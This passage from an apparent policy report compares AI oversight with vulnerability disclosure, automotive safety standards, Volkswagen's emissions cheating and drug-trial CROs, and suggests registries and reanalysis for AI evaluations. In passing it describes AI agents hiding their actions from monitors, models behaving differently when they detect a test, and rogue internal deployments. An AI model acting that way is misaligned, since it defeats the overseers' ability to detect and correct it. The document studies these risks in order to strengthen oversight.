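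KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the review against Anthropic's figures and found its numbers accurate but its interpretation too harsh. By Anthropic's broader count, maintainers had patched 629 flaws, or 12% of the 5,087 reported to them, and they could hardly fix flaws that nobody had reported. The trend also looks different by that count, because maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws by November than the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) cited from the same dashboard in September. None of these totals include flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and fix quietly.

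Other parts of the criticism hold up better. Garrity found that, among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

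Those rejections are compatible with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as real. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without any outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

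Everyone counting these findings has something to sell. Anthropic sells the models, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs a small scanning service and says 80% of its 120 findings have been fixed. To compare the three, a buyer would need to know who checked each finding and how long ago the maintainers heard about it, and most buyers won't go to that trouble.

The figures also show that when findings are easy to produce, the work can shift to sorting them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said its human reviewers were the bottleneck. Its new scanner lets maintainers sort the findings, which removes the bottleneck for Anthropic but adds to volunteers' workload. AI evaluators could cause a similar problem at a developer if they report more suspicious behaviors than its staff can investigate.

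### What carries over to AI oversight

Deployers of AI agents should be able to learn about frequent, minor failures much as offices learned about spam. Suppose a company's agents make 40 small but costly mistakes a month, such as emailing the wrong customer or overwriting a file. If a new monitor cuts that to 20, the company will probably notice within a month or two, and it can switch vendors if the number doesn't fall. Vendors that compete to reduce such failures therefore have an incentive to improve.

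The illustrative deployer's $20 million loss, by contrast, has a 4% chance of happening each year, so the deployer has a 66% chance of avoiding it for ten years. A monitor that halves the risk raises this to 82%. If a company starts out thinking a monitor is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, ten years without a loss should raise its estimate of the chance that the monitor works from 50% to only 55%, and by then the vendor would have replaced the product many times.

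Security that stops common attacks can still miss rare ones. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The victims included federal agencies and large technology companies with some of the best security available. The intrusion went unnoticed for months, until the security company FireEye discovered that it was a victim too. An AI monitor that is excellent at catching clumsy agents might similarly miss one that hides what it is doing, and buyers couldn't learn this from the monitor's sales record.

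Staged attacks are the best substitute that cybersecurity offers for experience with rare failures. Like a penetration tester, a developer can instruct an AI agent to misbehave as skillfully as it can and count how often a monitor catches it. The result depends on how well the staged attack imitates a real one, but it gives buyers a way to compare monitors before a disaster.

AI policy could also borrow from breach-notification laws, which made companies tell the people they had harmed, so that customers, insurers and competitors all learned of the breaches. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the office keeps individual reports confidential. If AI incidents remain mostly confidential, deployers will have to learn from their own failures, and each will see only a few.

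## Automotive functional safety, where carmakers pass requirements down to suppliers

Carmakers buy much of their electronics from other companies, and they can't tell by inspecting a steering controller whether it will fail in its tenth year. They manage this risk by telling suppliers how carefully to develop each part and asking for evidence that they did so.

Functional safety is protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics. Its main standard for cars, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and describes the goal as the absence of "unreasonable risk" from such malfunctions. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, points out that the standard doesn't define unreasonable risk. In practice, engineers decide which risks are unreasonable by scoring each hazard.

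### Scoring a hazard

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, scored the hazards of a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. They considered 48 driving situations. In one of them, the car is traveling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway and could hit a solid object beside the road. The result depends heavily on whether the driver is paying attention:

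| Question | Inattentive driver | Attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad could the injuries be? (S0 to S3) | S3, possibly fatal | S3 |
| Exposure: how common is the situation? (E0 to E4) | E4, over 10% of driving time | E4 |
| Controllability: can people avoid the harm? (C0 to C3) | C3, difficult or impossible | C1, simple |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | D | B |

The standard uses a table to convert the scores into a level, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough. Each hazard gets the highest level found in any of its situations.

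A carmaker that keeps drivers attentive can therefore use parts with less demanding safety requirements for this hazard. Becker and colleagues didn't assume drivers would be attentive, because some research suggests that distracted drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. They also rated the opposite hazard, steering too much, at ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

The scores leave room for optimism. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control that a driver leaves on while taking a curved exit ramp. The car may not slow down and could hit the one ahead, which could be fatal (S3). But the situation is uncommon (E2), and the standard's examples suggest that drivers can easily cope (C1 at most). The total is 6, so this situation requires no safety level. Van Eikema Hommes would use severity alone when there are no good data on the other two scores. An AI developer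 scoring its own hazards would usually have even less data.

The level determines how strict the development must be. For ASIL D hardware, Texas Instruments (2020) gives a limit of 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours, compared with 100 for levels B and C. The chip maker Renesas explains that this is an average over the system's operating life. If a car runs for 8,000 hours in its lifetime, the limit allows about 80 failures in a million cars. The design must also guard against at least 99% of the faults that would be dangerous by themselves, and 90% of those that would be dangerous only in combination.

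### From the carmaker to the chip

The carmaker turns each hazard into a safety goal. One such goal, rated ASIL D, is to prevent excessive steering while lane centering is on. Engineers then work out what each part has to do to meet the goals. Becker and colleagues started with five safety goals and produced 47 functional safety requirements for the controller, sensors, power supply and other parts, along with 26 additional requirements.

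Much of this work falls to suppliers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) requires the customer and supplier to agree on who does which safety work and what evidence they will exchange, and to record this in a development interface agreement. The same rules apply at every level of the supply chain, so a steering supplier makes a similar agreement with its own software supplier. Customers must also consider whether a supplier can do the work, and may look at the results of its earlier safety assessments. A supplier that does careful work on one car therefore has a better chance of winning the next contract, a kind of reward that many cybersecurity vendors lack.

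Chip makers often don't know which car their product will go into, so they develop it as a "safety element out of context", assuming what the requirements will be and listing the conditions for safe use in a manual. Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262* describes the same approach for design blocks inside chips. The buyer has to check that the assumptions fit its system. If they don't, the buyer needs extra protection or a different part, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association.

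General-purpose AI models are in a similar position, since their developers can't foresee every use. A developer could publish the conditions under which its safety evidence holds, such as which tools the model may use and what monitoring is required. A bank that gave the model more power than those conditions allow would know it needed new tests, and might buy them from an independent vendor.

### How a voluntary standard became a condition of sale

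ZVEI concludes that compliance with ISO 26262 is necessary, even though the standard is not a law and ZVEI says carmakers do not need it to get a vehicle approved. Most contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so a supplier that ignores the standard may not get the contract, and would be in breach of it if it did.

Carmakers insist on compliance with ISO 26262 partly because of product liability. As ZVEI describes German law, a carmaker must pay for damage unless it can prove that it developed the product using state-of-the-art methods. That usually requires at least full compliance with the standard, and even full compliance may not be enough. Only a judge can decide whether a company needed to comply in a particular case, and by then it is too late to redo the engineering.

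American courts can give voluntary standards force in a similar way. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Toyota Camry that accelerated out of control and killed a passenger. An expert who had examined Toyota's source code testified that it broke many of the industry's voluntary coding rules. The technical question was far from settled, since NASA had found no electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyotas two years earlier. But a company that can't show it followed accepted practice is in a weak position before a jury.

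AI developers may soon face more of this pressure because a new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Developers will then have more reason to show that they followed a recognized standard, although AI has no standard as widely accepted as ISO 26262.

The bigger obstacle is bargaining power. A carmaker is usually a supplier's most important customer, so it can make the supplier pay for mistakes. When General Motors recalled its electric Bolt over battery fires, its battery supplier, LG, agreed to cover about $1.9 billion of the $2 billion cost. In AI, the supplier is often the stronger party. A small company that builds a product on a frontier model has little power over how OpenAI or Google trains it, and standard contracts usually limit the developer's liability for losses the model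 causes. Only governments, and perhaps the largest corporate customers, could impose requirements on AI developers the way carmakers do on their suppliers.

Demand for functional safety also does not depend on proof that the standard saves lives, which would be hard to get. When NHTSA investigated crashes from 2005 to 2007, it traced only about 2% mainly to the vehicle, and most of those involved tires or brakes. Cars contain far more software now, but even a very effective standard for electronics might barely change the crash statistics.

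### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards as performance tests, so both it and the manufacturer can check the result. It doesn't approve a car before sale, but it can buy one, test it and force a recall.

In Europe, a national authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A laboratory known as a technical service carries out or witnesses the tests, and the manufacturer normally pays for them. The TÜV companies and Dekra, large German inspection firms, do this work. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them.

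Type approval is better for independent testers because every new type brings them paid work. Under self-certification, the manufacturer decides how much outside testing to buy. American AI policy is closer to self-certification, although the White House accord adds a promise to hire an outside auditor.

Vehicles still need checks after they are approved for sale. Since 2020, EU countries have had to test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. Germany registers nearly 3 million cars a year, so its minimum is only around 70 tests. The main deterrent is the fine, which the European Commission can impose on manufacturers at up to €30,000 per vehicle.

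### Who gets paid

Component makers receive the most money. Infineon's automotive division alone had revenue of more than €8 billion in its 2024 financial year. Carmakers would have bought most of those chips without ISO 26262, so the figure reflects the size of the market the standard governs rather than spending on safety. Suppliers can use certificates to stand out from competitors. In November 2026, the inspection firm TÜV Rheinland certified LG's central gateway, which passes data between a car's other computers, to ASIL D (wallstreetONLINE's *LG ELECTRONICS EARNS FIRST ASIL D PRODUCT CERTIFICATION FOR AUTOMOTIVE CENTRAL GATEWAY* (2026)).

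Software tool vendors benefit because the standard also applies to tools. According to ZVEI, engineers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely they would be to notice. A program that generates code needs strict qualification if nobody checks its output, but none if engineers fully test the code afterwards. Carmakers can qualify a tool themselves, or make the process easier by buying one that comes with evidence. For example, Verifysoft had TÜV SÜD certify a program that measures how much of the code a set of tests runs, according to Elektroniknet's *Erweitertes TÜV-Zertifikat für Code-Coverage-Analyser*. Similar rules could apply to AI evaluation software.

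Consultants and assessors sell expertise. In *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)*, DNV offers to find gaps in a company's compliance, evaluate its processes and carry out the independent checks that the standard requires. Two of the largest firms of this kind, TÜV SÜD and Dekra, had revenue of about €3 billion and €4 billion in 2023, but they also inspect used cars and do much else. These totals don't show how much came from functional safety, though it was probably a small part.

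If AI oversight developed the same way, most of the money would go to the developers' own engineering and the tools they buy for it, and independent assessment would be a smaller business.

### Assessors inside the company

Many of the people who check functional safety work for the company they are checking. ZVEI describes three steps. First, project members review a colleague's documents. Then an auditor, who may come from the quality department, checks that the team followed the required processes. Finally, a safety assessor judges whether the system is safe enough, relying largely on the earlier results.

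The assessor must be more independent at higher safety levels. ASIL A requires no assessment. At ASIL B, where assessment is only recommended, anyone who didn't produce the work can do it. At ASIL C, the assessor must belong to a different team and report to a different boss. ASIL D requires someone from another department or organization who is independent of the developers in management, resources and authority over the release. A carmaker can therefore assess its most dangerous systems without hiring an outsider. Under the same rule, a frontier AI developer's safety department could assess the company's own models if it had that degree of independence from the teams that built them.

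Van Eikema Hommes doubts that more independence would always help. Reviewers with no connection to a design may not know the technology well enough to find its flaws, especially when the engineers make a persuasive case. A company may also have only a few experts in each area. Apollo Research and GovAI make a related argument for having AI evaluators work inside developers.

Outside assessors don't necessarily have formal credentials either. In 2020, ZVEI reported that no qualification scheme for assessors existed and that carmakers didn't expect assessment firms to be accredited. The industry relied on experience and reputation. That seems to work well enough because the carmaker is also likely to examine the supplier's evidence closely, since it has its own engineers and a lot to lose. A company that buys access to an AI model usually has neither the expertise nor the documents to check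 the vendor's evidence this way.

### Learned behavior and frequent updates

Engineers can estimate how often a chip will fail from data on similar parts. They can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out, so ISO 26262 relies on careful development. This approach works best when someone can write down what the software should do and check the code against it. An AI model learns its behavior from data rather than having it written line by line, and further training can change it.

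Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures are rarer than 10 per billion hours, a company would need about 300 million operating hours without one. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would take about eight years to accumulate them. By then the company would have updated the software many times, and each update could have changed the failure rate.

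ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, such as a camera system that fails to recognize a pedestrian in low sunlight. Engineers look for conditions that cause such failures, test the system in them, and search for others they haven't thought of. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD certified that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complied with ISO 21448 (Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026)). The certificate is evidence that Mobileye looked for problems methodically, but a buyer can't learn from it how often the brakes will fail to react.

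ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which engineers should derive safety requirements for an AI system, including a definition of the inputs it has to handle, an analysis of how it could fail, and shortcomings discovered in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for this model, but a system with complex sensors would also need ISO 21448.

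*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that the new specification, ISO/PAS 8800, shifts attention from the code to the data and tools. But it criticizes the specification for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. No one has done this for cars that drive themselves some of the time but may ask the driver to take over. General-purpose AI is further behind, because there is no agreement even on the acceptable risk for the whole system.

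Engineers can avoid the problem by putting a simpler monitor around the AI component. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the component's behavior against formal rules and switches the car to a safe state when it detects a failure. Engineers then have to verify the monitor rather than the AI. This is promising where people can specify dangerous behavior in advance and the system has a safe state, as a car does when it slows down. A monitor for coding agents can block an action, which is a kind of safe state, but no set of formal rules separates all harmful code from harmless code. Vendors can use another AI model to make that judgment, but then they have to show that model is reliable.

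Frequent updates distinguish AI from cars less than they used to. Elektrobit's *The road to reliable collaboration* notes that the development of a car's software platform now continues after the sale. The industry has responded by certifying the update process. Tu (2026), in *Foxtron clears another hurdle in the race to make SDVs globally compliant*, reports that Dekra certified the electric car company Foxtron to ISO 24089, a standard for software updates. AI assessors could sell a similar service, checking how a developer decides which updates need new tests. This would be cheaper than fully assessing every update, but it would protect people only if the developer could tell which changes were dangerous.

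### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen built diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In the test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software checked signals such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. It weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

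Approval before sale didn't catch Volkswagen's emissions cheating in Europe or in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency approves emissions in advance even though carmakers certify safety themselves. ISO 26262 would not have caught it either, because the standard addresses malfunctions and the software worked as Volkswagen intended.

The evidence came from a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The university published the results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators misleading explanations for more than a year and admitted the truth in September 2015, after they threatened not to approve its next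 models.

The study cost well under $100,000, and the scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. A donor had to pay for the study because no ordinary customer had much reason to buy such a test. Volkswagen didn't want the results, and most of the pollution harmed people other than the cars' owners, much as in the earlier example of the $1 trillion AI accident.

In 2017, the EU added emissions tests on public roads, which are harder for software to recognize because traffic and routes vary. AI evaluators need tests that are also hard to recognize, since models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to. A developer could help by giving evaluators records of ordinary use, so they can build more realistic tests.

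## Contract research organizations, which run tests a regulator demands

Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on tests that can keep their own products off the market, because they can't sell a new drug without them. Contract research organizations (CROs) run many of these tests for a fee. Volkswagen, by contrast, had no reason to pay for a test that might reveal problems with its cars.

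Under US drug rules, the sponsor of a trial is the organization that starts it and takes responsibility for it (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*). A contract research organization (CRO) is an independent contractor that takes over one or more of the sponsor's duties. According to the annual report of Medpace, a large CRO (*Form 10-K*), a full-service firm helps design the trial, choose countries and hospitals, recruit patients, check the hospitals' records, run laboratory tests, analyze the data and write documents for the regulator.

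A CRO produces the evidence that a regulator uses to decide whether a drug is good enough to sell. Most AI evaluations are not reviewed by a regulator, so readers often treat the evaluator's conclusion as final.

### Why drug companies hire outsiders

The last stage of testing before approval, phase III, usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients and takes one to four years. A small company with one promising drug might need 150 people in 20 countries for three years and none of them afterwards. A CRO can then move them to another customer's trial. Large drug companies have their own research departments, which Medpace counts among its competitors, but they also hire CROs. Fortrea, another large CRO, says in its *Form 10-K* (2026) that they do so for flexibility, lower costs and faster trials.

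Speed is worth a lot because a drug's patent keeps running during the trials. If a drug will earn $1 million a day until its patent expires, a CRO that finishes 60 days sooner is worth $60 million more to the sponsor. This rewards CROs for organizing trials well but also tempts them to sacrifice quality for speed.

Patents also make outsourcing safer for drug companies. A rival that learns about a patented drug from a careless CRO still can't sell it. A frontier developer protects its training methods mainly by keeping them secret, so it has more to lose from a careless evaluator.

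The industry is large. Fortrea cites a forecast that drug companies will spend about $145 billion on clinical development in 2026, and estimates it could compete for about $41 billion of that. IQVIA (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $16.3 billion, including $8.9 billion from research services, and about 93,000 employees. ICON (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $8.3 billion, and Medpace's was $2.5 billion, according to BioSpectrum Jobs' *Medpace Holdings 2025 Financial Results* (2026). Several hundred smaller firms offer narrower services.

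These three companies earned nearly $20 billion from research, though they passed some of it on to hospitals and other suppliers. That is more than 30 times the $600 million a year that six frontier developers might pay for oversight in the earlier illustration. CROs can also plan further ahead than AI evaluators. At the end of June 2026, IQVIA had $34.2 billion of research work under contract, more than three years' worth at its current pace, although customers can cancel most contracts at short notice.

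### Approval as the source of demand

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A 1962 amendment, which followed the thalidomide disaster, also required them to show that the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence, and until it approves a drug, the company may not sell it commercially or test-market it.

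The FDA won't approve a drug without trials, so a company has reason to pay for them even if it is already certain the drug works. If it expects to earn $2 billion from the drug, running a $300 million trial leaves it $1.7 billion better off, even though the trial teaches it nothing. Its decision hardly depends on how risky it thinks the drug is or what share of any harm it would have to pay for. The judgment-proof problem, which limits what a frontier developer would pay to prevent a catastrophe, therefore does little to reduce demand for drug trials.

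Approval rules also make drugs slower and more expensive to develop. Fortrea cites estimates that a new drug takes about a decade to reach the market and costs $2.23 billion on average. Patients wait years for drugs that turn out to work, and some useful drugs probably never get developed because their trials would cost more than they could earn.

### From the protocol to the regulator's decision

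Before a trial starts, the sponsor or its CRO writes a protocol that says who may take part, what dose they get, what the drug is compared with and how long the trial lasts. For a trial meant to support approval, the protocol also names the primary outcome, which is the result that determines whether the trial succeeds. For a heart drug, this might be the number of deaths within three years. The sponsor files its protocols with the FDA as part of an application and can't begin testing on people until the application takes effect.

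Choosing the outcome in advance makes a company less likely to pass a drug trial by luck. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to help on any one outcome. A company that measured 20 unrelated outcomes and reported the best would have a 64% chance of an apparent success, compared with 5% if it had to name a single outcome beforehand.

Registration lets outsiders check that the sponsor kept to its plan. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to list most drug trials beyond phase I on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They generally have to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome.

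In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. It is hard to believe that drugs suddenly became so much worse, though registration may not explain the whole drop, since other research practices were changing at the time and better existing treatments are harder to improve on.

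Sponsors often miss the deadline for posting trial results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of trials whose results were due, and had posted them at all for 64%. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had never done so.

Under 21 CFR 312.52, as set out in LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its duties to a CRO. It must do so in writing, and any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. If a contract covers visits to hospitals but doesn't mention reports of serious side effects, for example, the sponsor still has to make those reports. The sponsor must also give the FDA the CRO's name and either a list of the transferred duties or a statement that it has transferred them all. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors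 and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), an FDA official said that sponsors run into problems when the transfer is unclear.

A CRO that accepts a duty answers to the FDA for it. The agency can reject the data, stop the trial or bar the CRO from working on drug applications. Medpace, a CRO, warns investors that it might also have to repeat a badly run trial at its own expense or pay the customer damages.

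FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and CROs and compare original patient records with the data in the application, but they can't visit many. A government inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years. Visits can also miss fraud. Chromatography Online (2025) describes Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker whose analysts falsified test results. Inspectors concentrated on the paper records, which looked adequate, rather than the electronic ones, and the fraud was discovered only after a whistleblower prompted another inspection.

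Finally, the FDA's own statisticians can reanalyze individual patients' data, including data from trials that the sponsor never published. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because many of those the FDA had not judged positive were either unpublished or published with a favorable interpretation.

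A drug's sponsor chooses the CRO, pays it and can refuse to hire it again, but the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. A flattering report is of little use to the sponsor if the FDA rejects it, so the sponsor has good reason to pay for work that will hold up under FDA review. The CRO usually earns its fee whether or not the drug succeeds.

CROs still have some reasons to please their customers. One customer provided about 18% of Fortrea's revenue in 2025. Medpace says it has sometimes invested in its customers or agreed to share their risks, and may do so again. A CRO that owns part of a drug company gains if regulators approve the company's drug.

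### Falsified studies

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, by Rosner and Markowitz, reports that IBT had conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories. In the 1970s, investigators discovered that it had falsified safety studies. Courts convicted employees of both IBT and one of its customers, Monsanto, so customers can't be assumed to be honest either.

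The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved some pesticides on the basis of IBT's data. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* recounts that the FDA found similar problems when it looked at other laboratories. The FDA responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in June 1979, and the EPA later adopted its own version. The rules require a written protocol for each study, one scientist responsible for the whole study, a quality assurance unit separate from the people doing the work, and an archive of the raw data. They make it much harder for a laboratory to report an experiment it didn't do, though they can't ensure that the experiment was designed to answer a useful question.

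CROs have continued to produce unreliable data. A generic drug maker usually runs a bioequivalence study rather than repeating the original drug's large trials. The study tests whether the generic delivers the same amount of active substance in the body. Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, ran many such studies for European companies. Walder Wyss' *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) reports that an inspection found irregularities in the CRO's data and inadequate documents and computer systems.

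The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. In December 2023 it recommended suspending many of them. Some companies asked for a second review, but the agency confirmed its recommendation in March 2024, according to its *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). To get a suspension lifted, a company must supply new evidence of bioequivalence. *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO* notes that countries could delay a suspension by up to two years if patients had no good alternative.

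The agency has acted against other CROs for similar reasons. The European Medicines Agency's *Synchron Research Service* describes a case in Ahmedabad. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reports that inspectors at a third Indian firm, Panexcell, noticed that samples from different patients were exceptionally similar. They could see this because they had the underlying data, whereas a summary of the results would probably have looked normal.

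Suspensions give drug makers a reason to check their laboratories. Suppose a company saves $200,000 by using a careless laboratory but loses $10 million if a regulator suspends its drug. Using that laboratory saves money on average only if the chance of suspension is below 2%. If inspections are rare, the penalty therefore has to be large to deter companies from using careless laboratories.

The Synapse case also shows the danger of relying on a few testers, since problems at one laboratory cast doubt on hundreds of medicines. If most AI developers used the same two or three evaluators, a flaw in one evaluator's methods could undermine the evidence for many models.

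### Do sponsors get the results they want?

Sponsors probably influence evidence mainly in ways other than fraud. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, combined the findings of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in the industry-sponsored studies.

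| Finding | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favor the sponsor's product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favor the sponsor's product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be very informative. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

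The industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the methods that reviewers check, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got the drug. So a checklist of good methods would have missed whatever made the results more favorable. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can shape a study, such as framing the question, choosing the design, and reporting results selectively.

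The studies in the review differed in more than who paid for them, so its senior author, Lisa Bero, seems to go too far in calling it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. Companies may prefer to fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, and those trials would succeed more often even if nobody did anything wrong. That preference can't easily explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies, though this finding comes from only six papers. Experiments that change who pays the assessor, covered in the next section, better isolate the effect of payment.

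The review also grouped studies by sponsor, not by whether a CRO ran them, so it doesn't show whether hiring an outside firm makes results more or less favorable. Its most useful warning for AI is that even a well-run test can favor the developer, who could have picked one that its model was sure to pass.

### Why the comparison with AI is weak

In the United States and Europe, developers generally don't need a regulator to accept their safety evidence before they release a model. Existing laws and voluntary commitments require much less than drug approval does. An AI evaluator therefore can't count on regulator-required tests, the main source of a CRO's income, and its customer can ignore a bad result or stop the test.

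Even a rule that covered every release would apply later in development than the drug rules do. A sponsor needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer, often years before any sale. The closest equivalent in AI would be a check before a developer's own staff started using a powerful model as an agent. METR's finding about rogue deployments inside AI companies suggests that some of the risk begins with this internal use.

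Alignment also has no agreed outcome to measure, whereas clinical researchers can count deaths or heart attacks. AI evaluators can count how often a model deceives people in staged situations, but nobody knows how well this predicts what the model will do when it has more power and a real reason to deceive.

Doctors have learned to be careful about such stand-ins. In the 1980s, they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial of two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Researchers could discover the mistake because deaths were easy to count. If an alignment test were misleading in the same way, evaluators might have nothing better to check it against.

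Clinical trials aren't good at finding rare harms either. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Regulators therefore monitor drugs after approval and withdraw the dangerous ones. This works less well for a product whose worst failure might be irreversible.

The other big difference is that AI developers release new models every few months, so a phase III trial of typical length would often end after the model was obsolete. An approved drug stays the same molecule for decades, so each year of use adds to the evidence about it, while evidence about an AI model becomes less relevant as its developer changes the model.

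A bioequivalence test for AI would let an evaluator show that an updated model was as safe as the last one without starting again. Such tests work for generic drugs because the amount of a substance in the blood is a good guide to its effects. No known measurement is as good a guide to how an AI model will behave, and two models with similar test scores can behave quite differently.

### Controls that AI could copy without licensing

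Several of the controls on drug trials don't depend on a regulator's approval, and evaluators and developers could adopt them now. The easiest is to write down, before testing begins, which behaviors they will measure, how many attempts the model will get, and what result would delay its release. They could then deposit this plan with a third party. The plan could leave out the test questions, which the developer shouldn't see.

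If OpenAI and Apollo Research had filed the scope of Apollo's pilot beforehand, outsiders could have compared it with what Apollo eventually got to examine. That would have been useful in the dispute over whether OpenAI had narrowed the pilot.

A public registry of evaluations would reveal tests that never led to a report. METR allowed developers to leave its risk exercise silently, so readers can't tell whether any did. But that option may have persuaded some developers to join. A registry would work better if customers expected every developer to take part, since refusing to join would then look bad too.

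Clinical trial registration is encouraging evidence that private organizations can create that expectation. Two years before the US law on registration, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that sponsors hadn't registered. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. The editors could impose this condition because companies wanted their trials in those journals. Insurers, large corporate customers and government buyers might be able to impose a similar condition for AI evaluations, at least if several of them asked for the same thing.

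Developers could also copy the rule on transferred duties at almost no cost. The contracts that six companies have to sign under the White House accord could list every control the auditor will assess and state that the company remains responsible for the rest. If the companies published these lists, outsiders could easily tell when an audit was narrow.

Reanalysis is more expensive but probably more valuable. An evaluator could keep full records of its tests and let a second evaluator, or a government institute, rescore a random sample. The second team might find errors or overly generous descriptions of mediocre results. Developers would have to show another organization confidential material, but the sample could be small and the reviewers could work on the developer's premises.

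Inspections are the hardest control to copy. An FDA inspector has legal authority to demand records, whereas an AI auditor sees only what its contract allows. A developer could agree to a few unannounced visits a year, on dates the auditor chose. It could still refuse entry, but that would break a specific promise, and the auditor could say so in its report if the contract protected its right to publish.

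## Can an assessor stay independent when the assessed company pays?

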